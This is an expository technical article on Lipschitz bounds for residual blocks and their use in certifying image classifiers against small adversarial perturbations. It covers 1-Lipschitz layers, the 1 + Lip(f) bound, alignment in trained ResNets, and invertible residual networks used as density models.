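# Lipschitz bounds for residual blocks and 1-Lipschitz residual networks

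## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a classifier, and what a residual network is

A 1-Lipschitz residual network is a neural network with skip connections whose output never changes by more than its input does. Researchers build image classifiers with this property because they can then compute, for a given image, a distance within which provably no change to the pixels alters the predicted class. Ordinary classifiers lack this guarantee, and attackers can often change their predictions with a perturbation too small for a person to notice. Many training methods meant to fix this weakness have also come without a guarantee. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many defences accepted at one 2018 conference were found to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

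### Lipschitz constants and the product bound

A classifier takes an image as a long list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The bars stand for the l2 norm, or Euclidean length. If L is 3, two inputs one unit apart have outputs at most three units apart. A function with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive.

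The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks distances along a set of perpendicular directions, so the largest is the most W can stretch any distance. The offset b doesn't affect the constant because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU, the most familiar nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists this constant with those of other common activations.

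The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is computationally hard to find, but an upper bound is easy to compute. If f stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most Lip(f), and g then stretches the result by at most Lip(g), the two together stretch it by at most Lip(f) · Lip(g). Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the layerwise product bound, which needs only one spectral norm per linear layer. The usual algorithm can underestimate that norm, however, so the computed product may not be a valid upper bound.

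The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. It allows for the worst case, in which the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2 and the product bound is 4. But the pair returns every input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth. Ten layers with constants of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if the network's true constant is much smaller. In a small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the usual way, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

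Orthogonal layers are the exception. All their singular values equal 1, so they have no worst direction to line up with the next layer's. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) call orthogonal matrices fundamental to 1-Lipschitz networks because they make the product bound tight.

### From the bound to a certificate

Suppose the score of the correct class t exceeds every other class's score by at least M, the margin, and the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Adding a perturbation of length ε to the image then changes the scores by a vector Δ of length at most Lε.

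For a rival class w to catch up, its score must gain M on the score of t, so Δ_w − Δ_t must be at least M. For a Δ of fixed length, the rival gains most when its score rises and the correct score falls by equal amounts, with every other score left alone. Each of the two then moves by ‖Δ‖/√2, which makes the gain √2 ‖Δ‖. No perturbation can do better than √2 Lε, and the prediction is therefore stable whenever

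ε < M / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues published this certificate in 2018, along with a sharper version for networks that end in a linear layer. If L′ is a Lipschitz bound for the layers before it, and w_t and w_i are the rows of the final layer's weight matrix for the correct class and a rival, then L′ ‖w_t − w_i‖ can replace √2 L for that pair of classes.

For example, a margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5/1.414, or about 0.354, when L = 1, but only 0.0035 when L = 100. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the smaller radius is less than one step (1/255) in one colour value of one pixel, so the certificate is valid but useless in practice.

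A large margin does not give a large certified radius if the Lipschitz constant L is also large. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so the radius stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A standard 56-layer residual network classified a photograph with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. By the formula above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

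A small Lipschitz constant L is not enough by itself, because a function that ignores its input is perfectly stable but useless. Training must also produce large margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the training loss, where c is the radius they want to certify. The loss is then low only when the correct class wins by enough to certify that radius. They describe the result as an interpolation between an expressive but jagged function and a constant one, a trade-off that recurs throughout the field.

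### Certified accuracy and the benchmarks

Clean accuracy is ordinary test accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and provably keeps in the same class under every perturbation of length up to ε. Correctness is a separate condition because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong prediction can be certified over a whole neighbourhood. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since an image without a certificate may still be safe if the bound on L is too pessimistic to prove it.

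Most of the experiments use the same few image collections. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 held back for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with far fewer examples of each. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

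On the smaller datasets, papers usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, again with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. The example above with L = 1 would count as certified at the first two radii but not the third. On ImageNet, a radius of 1 is also common. Each radius limits the total change across the whole image. A perturbation of length 36/255 could move one colour value in one pixel by 36 steps out of 255, or it could move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about two-thirds of a step each. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture also moves each value by about two-thirds of a step.

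Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. Xu and colleagues, in *LOT* (2022), a paper on orthogonal convolutions, report these results for a 1-Lipschitz version of an 18-layer residual network:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.85% | 45.46% | 25.43% | 11.35% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.09% | 12.83% | 5.90% | 2.62% |

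Later designs do better, but the shape of the decline is typical. The clean accuracy is also low compared with that of ordinary residual networks, which had passed 90% on CIFAR-10 years earlier.

The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes a majority vote. A more lopsided vote certifies a larger radius. This works with any classifier, and Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* that it was then the only certified defence to have scaled to ImageNet. But the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and a stronger guarantee needs more samples. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) report in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that smoothing can take up to 100,000 evaluations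 for a single image. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs only one forward pass, because the margin is computed directly from the scores and L is the same for every image.

### Residual blocks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced residual networks, or ResNets, because adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. On ImageNet, their plain network with 34 layers had a validation error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for the one with 18. Overfitting could not explain this, since the deeper network also did worse on the training images. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass the signal through unchanged, but training did not find this solution.

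Their remedy was to make passing the signal through the default. A residual block computes

y = x + f(x),

where the skip connection carries x unchanged and the branch f, typically two or three convolutional layers, learns only a correction. To leave its input alone, a block needs only to push the branch towards zero, which is much easier than getting a stack of nonlinear layers to imitate the identity. With skip connections added, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network barely changed, at 27.88%.

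He and colleagues thought that deep plain networks, which have no skip connections, were unlikely to be hard to train because of vanishing gradients, where the training signal dies out on its way back through many layers. Their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network, and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but left the reason open.

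The follow-up paper *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains more clearly what the skip connection contributes. If the only operation on the skip path is addition, the output of the last block is the original input plus the sum of all the branch outputs. Differentiating that sum gives a factor of the form 1 + (terms from the branches). Because of the 1, part of the gradient reaches every block without passing through any weights. A 1,001-layer network built from such blocks reached an error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10.

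They also tested scaling down the skip connection. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, multiplying both the skip connection and the branch by 0.5 raised the error from 6.61% to 12.35%. Halving only the skip connection left the error above 20%. This is probably because the direct path carries less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the original signal after 54 halvings.

### Why 1-Lipschitz networks lose signal

An ordinary deep network stretches distances too much for a useful certificate. A 1-Lipschitz network has the opposite problem, because none of its layers can stretch any distance and most shrink some. During training, the gradient passes backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. In a 1-Lipschitz layer this matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, so the layer can shorten the gradient but not lengthen it.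 Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) named this loss of length "gradient norm attenuation" in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

The margins shrink in the same way. If each of 20 layers multiplies every distance by 0.9, the whole network has a true Lipschitz constant of about 0.12, so differences between images reach the final scores at about an eighth of their original size. A certificate computed with L = 1 then understates the safe radius roughly eightfold. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm does not prevent this, because it sets only the largest singular value to 1 and the others can still be small.

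Orthogonal layers prevent it. A square layer whose singular values all equal 1 preserves distances in the forward pass and gradient lengths in the backward pass. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but it still preserves gradient lengths if its rows are orthonormal. This restriction excludes fewer functions than one might expect. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its output has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, then every weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

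ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it zeroes the gradient wherever its input is negative. Anil and colleagues showed that a network of the kind just described must be linear if its activation is ReLU or any other monotonic 1-Lipschitz function applied to each number separately. In their experiments, constrained ReLU networks kept most activations positive, which preserved the gradient but removed much of the networks' nonlinearity.

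The usual replacement for ReLU is MinMax, which many papers call MaxMin. It groups the activations into pairs and sorts each pair. Given 3 and −1, ReLU returns 3 and 0, while MinMax returns −1 and 3. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the activation vector and of the gradient passed back through the layer. MinMax is still nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

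The absolute value function, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, shows the difference. Writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two weight matrices, each with a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. With MinMax, one can form the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, sort it, subtract the smaller from the larger and divide by √2. This also gives |x|, but both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1.

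A skip connection passes x on unchanged, which may be a simpler way to preserve the signal. The standard rule for sums bounds the Lipschitz constant of x + f(x) by one plus the constant of f. This bound exceeds 1 unless f is constant, so the rule cannot show that the block is 1-Lipschitz.

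## Why an ordinary skip connection is charged one plus the branch constant

The rule for a residual block takes one line to prove. Let d = x − y be the difference between two inputs, and let Df = f(x) − f(y) be the difference between the branch's outputs for them. The skip connection passes d through unchanged, so the outputs of the block differ by d + Df, and

‖d + Df‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖Df‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(f)) ‖d‖.

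By the triangle inequality, the sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. Combined with the definition of Lip(f), this gives Lip(x + f) ≤ 1 + Lip(f). The same proof works for the sum of any two functions, and Luo and colleagues also write it out for other norms. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) applied the rule to whole residual networks by multiplying the blocks' bounds together.

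### When the bound is exact

The bound is exact only if both steps are equalities, or arbitrarily close to equalities, for the same pair of inputs. The first step is an equality only if Df points in the same direction as d, and the second only if the branch stretches d by its full constant. For a linear branch f(x) = Ax, both conditions can hold exactly when A has a direction that it stretches the most and does not turn, which means that the spectral norm of A is also one of its eigenvalues.

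Three simple branches show how much depends on direction. Each has a Lipschitz constant of c.

If f(x) = cx, the block multiplies every difference by 1 + c, so the bound of 1 + c is exact. If f(x) = −cx, the branch subtracts from the skip connection's output, and the block's true constant is |1 − c|. If f rotates its input by 90 degrees and scales it by c, the difference between two branch outputs is perpendicular to the difference between their inputs, and the true constant is √(1 + c²) by Pythagoras's theorem. At c = 1 the three true constants are 2, 0 and about 1.41, but the bound is 2 in all three cases.

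No bound that depends only on the branch's Lipschitz constant c can be smaller than 1 + c, because the block x + f(x) reaches that value when f(x) = cx. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) similarly notes that 1 + Lip(f) is hard to improve for a generic branch f, and that getting a 1-Lipschitz block requires further assumptions about the form of f.

### How the error compounds with depth

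If a network has L blocks and every branch has Lipschitz constant c, the product bound is (1 + c)^L. With c = 1 and 12 blocks, the bound is 4,096. But if every branch is the 90-degree rotation, each block multiplies all distances by √2, and the true constant of the network is (√2)^12, or 64. The bound is 64 times too high, which makes the certified radius smaller by the same factor than the true constant would give.

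Multiplying out the blocks shows where the 4,096 comes from. Two linear blocks give (I + A)(I + B) = I + A + B + AB, which has one term for each route a signal can take, since it can follow either the skip connection or the branch at each block. Twelve blocks have 2^12 = 4,096 routes. When c = 1, every route in the rotation network delivers a copy of d at its original length. A route through k branches turns d by 90 degrees k times, so 992 copies point along d, 1,056 point against it, and 1,024 point in each of the two perpendicular directions. The perpendicular copies cancel, and the others cancel except for 64 that point against d. The product bound is 4,096 because it adds up the lengths as if all the copies pointed the same way.

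One way to limit the compounding is to use branches with smaller Lipschitz constants in deeper networks. If each of L branches has a constant of c/L, the product bound is (1 + c/L)^L, which stays below e^c at any depth. With c = 1, the bound is about 2.61 for 12 blocks, and the limit e is about 2.72.

The drawback is that the branch constants of all the blocks together can add up to no more than c. With c = 1, each of 12 branches can change a difference by at most a twelfth of its length, and each of 100 branches by at most a hundredth. However deep the network is, the branches' combined change to an input difference is less than e^c − 1 times its original length, or about 1.72 times when c = 1. The upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is also still above 1. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) derives both this bound and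 a matching lower bound, which limits how much the network can shrink differences.

### The exact condition for a 1-Lipschitz block

Squaring the length of the output difference, instead of applying the triangle inequality, keeps the information about direction:

‖d + Df‖² = ‖d‖² + 2 d·Df + ‖Df‖².

Here d·Df is the dot product, which is positive when the two vectors point broadly the same way and negative when they oppose each other. The block is 1-Lipschitz exactly when the left-hand side never exceeds ‖d‖², that is, when

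2 d·Df + ‖Df‖² ≤ 0 for every pair of inputs.

The term ‖Df‖² is positive whenever the branch output differs between the two inputs. The dot product must then be negative and large enough in magnitude to offset it, so the change in the branch output must have a component opposite to the input difference.

The branch f(x) = cx fails this test for every positive c. The rotation also fails, because its dot product is zero and nothing offsets ‖Df‖². The branch f(x) = −cx passes for every c from 0 to 2. So a block with a branch constant of 2 can be 1-Lipschitz, while one with a constant of 0.01 may not be. A constant above 2 always fails, because adding a vector more than twice as long as d gives a result longer than d.

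Li and colleagues removed skip connections from their networks, partly because the 1 + Lip(f) rule cannot certify a useful 1-Lipschitz block. But that rule ignores the sign of the dot product. Some later designs give the branch a form that guarantees the right sign. Others do not rely on the sign, for example because the whole block is linear and its constant is easy to compute.

For an ordinary block, some methods recover part of the lost information from the weights. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a bound that applies to blocks of the form x + G·ReLU(Wx), where G and W are weight matrices. The idea is to split ReLU(z) into z/2 + |z|/2. The first half is linear, so it merges with the skip connection into a single matrix, I + ½GW, whose spectral norm takes direction into account. Only the second half still pays the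 full price. The resulting bound is

‖I + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖,

which never exceeds the usual 1 + ‖G‖‖W‖. For the branch f(x) = −ReLU(x), the usual bound is 2, while this one is ½ + ½ = 1, the true constant. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) instead tests such a block with a matrix inequality, which requires finding a suitable positive multiplier for each hidden unit.

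### The argument from high dimension

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, suggest that 1 + Lip(f) is usually too high. The bound is tight only if the input that f stretches the most points in the same direction as its output. They presume that this is unlikely because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal.

Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image are indeed nearly perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.02. If Df were always perpendicular to d, a branch with a constant of 0.1 would give the block a constant of about 1.005, compared with a bound of 1.1.

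However, a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, not a typical one, and the difference matters even when the weights are random. Suppose f(x) = Ax, where A is a large square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled to have a spectral norm of c. For a randomly chosen d, the vector Ad is indeed almost perpendicular to d, but a high-dimensional space also has many more directions in which to find an exception. The largest value of v·Av over all unit vectors v is about 0.71c, because the symmetric part of such a matrix, (A + Aᵀ)/2, has a largest eigenvalue of about c/√2. The block therefore stretches some direction by at least 1 + 0.71c. For c = 0.1 that is about 1.07, which is much closer to the bound of 1.1 than to 1.005.

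So Hu and colleagues are probably right that the bound is rarely exact, but their argument does not show that the bound is far off. They also assume that the directions in a trained network behave like random ones.

### Directions in trained networks

Experiments on trained networks count against that assumption. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, computed the Jacobians of individual blocks in 56-layer and 110-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In most blocks a large share of the singular values were 1, so many small differences passed through at their original length. But a non-negligible number were above 1, so these blocks were not 1-Lipschitz. They also linearised whole stages, each made up of many blocks, and found a few very large singular values.

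They also sent random and adversarial perturbations of equal size through the 110-layer network. In the last stage, the random ones shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. The adversarial perturbations, which a certificate has to cover, had lined up with the direction that the final block stretches the most, while the random ones had not.

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, trained ResNets on five image datasets and computed the Jacobian of each branch, without its skip connection, at training images. The input directions that a branch stretched the most matched the output directions it sent them to, and they also matched the corresponding directions in other blocks. This alignment emerged during training. In similar networks trained without skip connections, the blocks did not align with each other.

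This kind of alignment makes the usual bounds exact. If a branch maps the direction it stretches most to that same direction, the block's constant is 1 + Lip(f). If all the blocks share that direction, the product bound is also exact. Li and Papyan found that the largest singular value of the branch in block i was close to 1/i in the later part of a 16-block network. In their idealised version, this holds from the first block and the alignment is perfect, so 16 blocks stretch the shared direction by (1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)…(1 + 1/16) = 17, which equals the product bound.

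They also suggest why training might produce alignment. In a much simplified model of a two-class network that penalizes large branch Jacobians, they prove that at least one optimal solution has aligned branches. A classifier lowers its loss by stretching the difference between an image and the decision boundary, and branches of a given size stretch it the most when they all push along the same line. Their experiments used unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which strengthens the alignment. They did not study networks trained for certification, where the loss discourages a large Lipschitz bound.

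Two studies of network weights seem at first to suggest the opposite. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) put the shuffled layers of a 48-block ResNet back in order. Each branch had an input matrix, a ReLU and an output matrix. In all 48 blocks, the product of the output and input matrices had a negative trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), ranging from −13.5 to −7.4. A negative trace means that, averaged over all input directions, the product's output has a negative component along its input.

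Park's explanation uses the same expansion as the exact condition above. If a block preserves lengths on average, then 2 d·Df + ‖Df‖² must average to zero, and since the second term is positive, the first must be negative on average. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found the same kind of structure in six families of language models and in ImageNet ResNets, again with mostly negative traces. But they dispute Park's explanation, because the block Jacobians in trained GPT-2 models were 5 to 12 times further from preserving lengths than in untrained ones. They suggest instead that the two ends of a branch receive correlated updates during training, which they call plausible but not proven.

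A negative average, whatever its cause, does not make a block 1-Lipschitz, because there can still be alignment in a few directions. For example, a branch in 100 dimensions might multiply 99 directions by −0.1 and the last one by 1. Its trace is −8.9, and the exact condition holds by a wide margin on average. But the block doubles any difference along the last direction, so its Lipschitz constant is 2, which equals 1 + Lip(f).

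### How large the gap is

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The upper bound was the layerwise product, with each residual block contributing a factor of one plus its branch constant. The lower bound was the largest Jacobian norm they found on 200,000 training images. The two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10^27 before training.

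The lower bound is probably much closer to how the network behaves on realistic images. Khromov and Singh tested this on an 18-layer ResNet by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at the averaged images were less than twice as large. But this search stayed close to the data, so the Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs could be higher.

Adding 1 for the skip connection explains very little of this gap, because the branch constants are large. The network has 16 residual blocks, so a bound of 10^27 is roughly a factor of 50 per block, ignoring the other layers. If a branch's true constant were 49, the skip connection could cancel at most 1 of it, so the block's true constant would lie between 48 and 50. The rule would overstate each block's constant by about 4% at most, and the product of all 16 by less than a factor of 2.

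The rest must come from multiplying the bounds for the layers within each branch and then the bounds for the blocks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to one cause that also affects networks without skip connections. The product bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, so it does not use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1.

Adding one for the skip connection matters much more when the branch constants are small, which is the goal of certified training. If a branch has a constant of 0.1, the true constant of its block can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. For 100 such blocks, the product bound is about 14,000, but the network's true constant is at most 1 if every branch satisfies the sign condition.

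## Invertible residual networks: keeping the branch constant below one

A branch constant below 1 makes a residual block invertible, though not necessarily 1-Lipschitz. Every output then comes from exactly one input, which a simple procedure can find. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2019) used this fact to build the i-ResNet, a single network intended to both classify images and model their distribution. The i-ResNet was not designed for certification, but it is a good test of how well certification works when only the branch constant is limited.

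### Why the block is invertible

Suppose the branch f has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, and y is a known output of the block. Recovering the input means solving y = x + f(x), which is the same as

x = y − f(x).

The unknown x appears on both sides, but one can put a guess into the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. Starting from x₀ = y, the rule is xₙ₊₁ = y − f(xₙ). For any two guesses u and v, y cancels:

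‖(y − f(u)) − (y − f(v))‖ = ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ c ‖u − v‖.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance between two guesses by at most c. The same holds for successive guesses, so the moves shrink geometrically and the guesses converge to a solution. A second solution is impossible, because a step would leave both solutions where they are and yet have to bring them closer together. This argument is the Banach fixed-point theorem. Adding up all the moves still to come after n steps gives a bound on the error:

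‖x − xₙ‖ ≤ cⁿ/(1 − c) · ‖x₁ − x₀‖.

When c = 0.5, ten steps reduce this bound about a thousandfold. When c = 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 steps.

For example, if the branch is f(x) = 0.5|x|, which has a constant of 0.5, and the output is y = 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625, .... They approach 2, which is correct because 2 + 0.5 · 2 = 3, and the error halves at every step.

If the branch is |x| instead, its constant is exactly 1 and the block sends every negative number to 0, so no procedure can recover a negative input. But some blocks with larger branch constants are invertible. The branch 2x gives the block 3x, which can be inverted by dividing by 3, although the iteration above diverges.

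### Limits in both directions

As before, let d be the difference between two inputs and Df the difference between the branch's outputs. The previous section showed that the block stretches d by at most 1 + c. The triangle inequality also limits how much the block can shrink it:

‖d + Df‖ ≥ ‖d‖ − ‖Df‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖d‖.

Two inputs are therefore at most 1/(1 − c) times as far apart as their outputs, so 1/(1 − c) is a Lipschitz bound for the inverse. A map is called bi-Lipschitz when both it and its inverse have Lipschitz bounds.

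The block x + 0.5|x| reaches both limits. Its slope is 1.5 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones, so its inverse has slopes of 2/3 and 2. *Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (Arndt, Dittmer and colleagues, 2023) proves that the inverse of a block with branch constant c is a block of the same kind, multiplied by 1/(1 − c²).

### How the constraint works in practice

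Each branch in Behrmann and colleagues' classifiers has three convolutions with 1-Lipschitz nonlinearities between them. During training, they estimate the spectral norm of each convolution by power iteration. If the estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient s, they scale the weights by s divided by the estimate. Otherwise they leave the weights unchanged. With three convolutions, the branch constant is at most s³, which is 0.729 for s = 0.9.

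Because power iteration can underestimate the norm, the researchers also computed the exact largest singular value of every convolution after training. In the i-ResNets, all these values were below 1 and roughly equal to s. In the ordinary networks trained for comparison, about two-thirds of the layers had values clearly above 1.

The constraint cost little accuracy unless it was strict:

| Coefficient s | Limit on the branch constant | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
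|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.38% | 6.69% | 23.97% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.40% | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.42% | 6.86% | 24.99% |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.40% | 6.93% | 25.99% |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.42% | 7.72% | 27.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.86% | 8.71% | 29.45% |

A standard 164-layer ResNet had errors of 5.50% on CIFAR-10 and 24.30% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, an i-ResNet of similar depth and width had an error of 8.03%, and Glow, an invertible network designed for generating images, had an error of at least 12.36%.

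Inverting the i-ResNets was also fast. Between 5 and 20 iterations per block gave visually perfect reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images and took 0.15 to 0.75 seconds per 100 images. The same procedure failed on the unconstrained CIFAR-10 network even with 100 iterations, but it succeeded on the unconstrained MNIST network. An unconstrained network can therefore be invertible, but it is hard to predict when.

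The method needs a branch whose Lipschitz constant is finite. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard attention layer in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. They built an invertible version by replacing the layer's dot products with distances.

### What the bounds are worth to a certifier

Behrmann and colleagues report no certified accuracy and say only that the Lipschitz bounds could plausibly help with adversarial robustness. The bounds hold but are too large to be useful in a deep network. With a branch constant of 0.9 and 12 blocks, the product bound is 1.9^12, or about 2,213. A margin of 0.5 would certify a radius of only 0.00016.

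The paper's own CIFAR networks are much deeper. Its appendix describes 39 blocks, while its main text gives 54. Even with 39 blocks, the product bound is about 1.9 billion for s = 0.9 and 99 for s = 0.5. These figures leave out the layers between the blocks, which rescale each channel by a learned factor and can stretch distances further.

Dividing each block's output by 1 + c makes the block 1-Lipschitz, and 12 such blocks have a product bound of 1. The drawback is that the division also shrinks the differences between images. With c = 0.9, everything depends on the direction of the branch's output:

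- If every branch is 0.9x, the division cancels the stretching exactly, and the network preserves all distances.
- If every branch rotates its input by 90 degrees and scales it by 0.9, the 12 blocks reduce all distances to about 1.6% of their original size.
- If every branch is zero, the blocks reduce distances to 1/2,213, or about 0.05%.
- If every branch is −0.9x, each block divides distances by 19, and almost nothing is left after 12 blocks.

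The margins shrink along with the distances. For linear branches like these, dividing the blocks by a constant only rescales the scores, so the certified radius does not change.

The division has another drawback. When the branch outputs zero, the block passes on only 53% of its input, which is close to the halving that nearly doubled the error of He and colleagues' 110-layer network.

Some i-ResNet blocks may satisfy the sign condition from the previous section and need no division, but a certifier cannot identify them from a limit on the branch constant.

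### What invertible blocks cannot do

An invertible network must give different images different features, but a classifier has to ignore most differences between images of the same class. The i-ResNet leaves the task of discarding these differences to its final layers, which average the features over the image and apply a linear classifier. Invertibility is a mild restriction in practice when c is close to one. With c = 0.9, 12 blocks can shrink a difference to as little as a trillionth of its size, which nearly discards it.

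The blocks also cannot reverse orientation. In one dimension, if a is less than b, the branch changes the gap between them by less than the gap itself, so a stays below b after every block. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, use this argument to prove that no stack of such blocks can compute −x. When they trained five blocks to do it on numbers between −10 and 10, the mean squared error was 33.39, about the same as always outputting zero.

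In higher dimensions, Behrmann and colleagues prove that the Jacobian of every block has a positive determinant, so no stack of blocks can represent a mirror reflection. A stack can still represent rotations. In two dimensions, the map x ↦ −x is a rotation by 180 degrees, and four blocks can produce it by rotating the plane 45 degrees each, with a branch constant of about 0.77. A single block cannot produce it, because its branch would have to be −2x, which has a constant of 2.

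A possible remedy is to give the network more dimensions than the data. When Zhang and colleagues added one extra coordinate, set to zero at the input, their network learned −x with an error below 10⁻¹⁰. They also prove that an i-ResNet with twice as many dimensions as the data can approximate any map that has a finite Lipschitz constant and a continuous inverse. Behrmann and colleagues had already added 13 channels of zeros to their images, and found that removing them lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 2%.

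Extra dimensions also let the network compute functions that are not invertible, such as class scores. Zhang and colleagues' construction keeps the input x in one set of coordinates and accumulates F(x) in another. Each of k blocks adds F(x)/k, and a final linear layer outputs the sum. Every branch constant is below 1 if k is larger than the Lipschitz constant of F.

So invertibility hardly limits what an i-ResNet can classify, but the product bound for this construction is poor. If F has a constant of 10 and the network uses 11 blocks, the bound is about 1,200. Expressiveness is a separate question for networks whose overall constant must stay at or below 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* addresses that question for a different type of block.

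### Density models

The i-ResNet is more useful where the inverse itself matters. A normalizing flow is an invertible map F that turns data, such as images, into Gaussian noise. Running it backwards turns noise into new images. It also assigns each image a probability density:

ln p(x) = ln p_noise(F(x)) + ln |det J_F(x)|.

Here J_F is the Jacobian of F, and its determinant measures how much F expands volume near x. Computing this determinant directly is too slow for images. For a residual block whose branch has Jacobian J, however, its logarithm equals the series

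tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …,

where tr is the trace. The series converges because the branch constant is below 1. Behrmann and colleagues estimated each trace with random vectors and cut the series off after 5 to 10 terms. Their model needed 3.45 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a measure on which lower is better, compared with 3.35 for Glow.

They blamed the gap mainly on the terms they had cut off, and later work supports this. In *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) trained a larger i-ResNet with the truncated series. Training exploited the error in the estimate, so the estimated score fell below 0.8 bits within 50 passes through the data while the true score fluctuated widely above 3.66.

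The Residual Flow stops the series at a random point and gives later terms more weight to compensate for the times they are left out. This makes the estimate correct on average while using about four terms per block. This estimate allowed a higher limit on the norm of each weight matrix, 0.98 instead of 0.90. With a new activation function added, the model reached 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the best comparable flow at the time.

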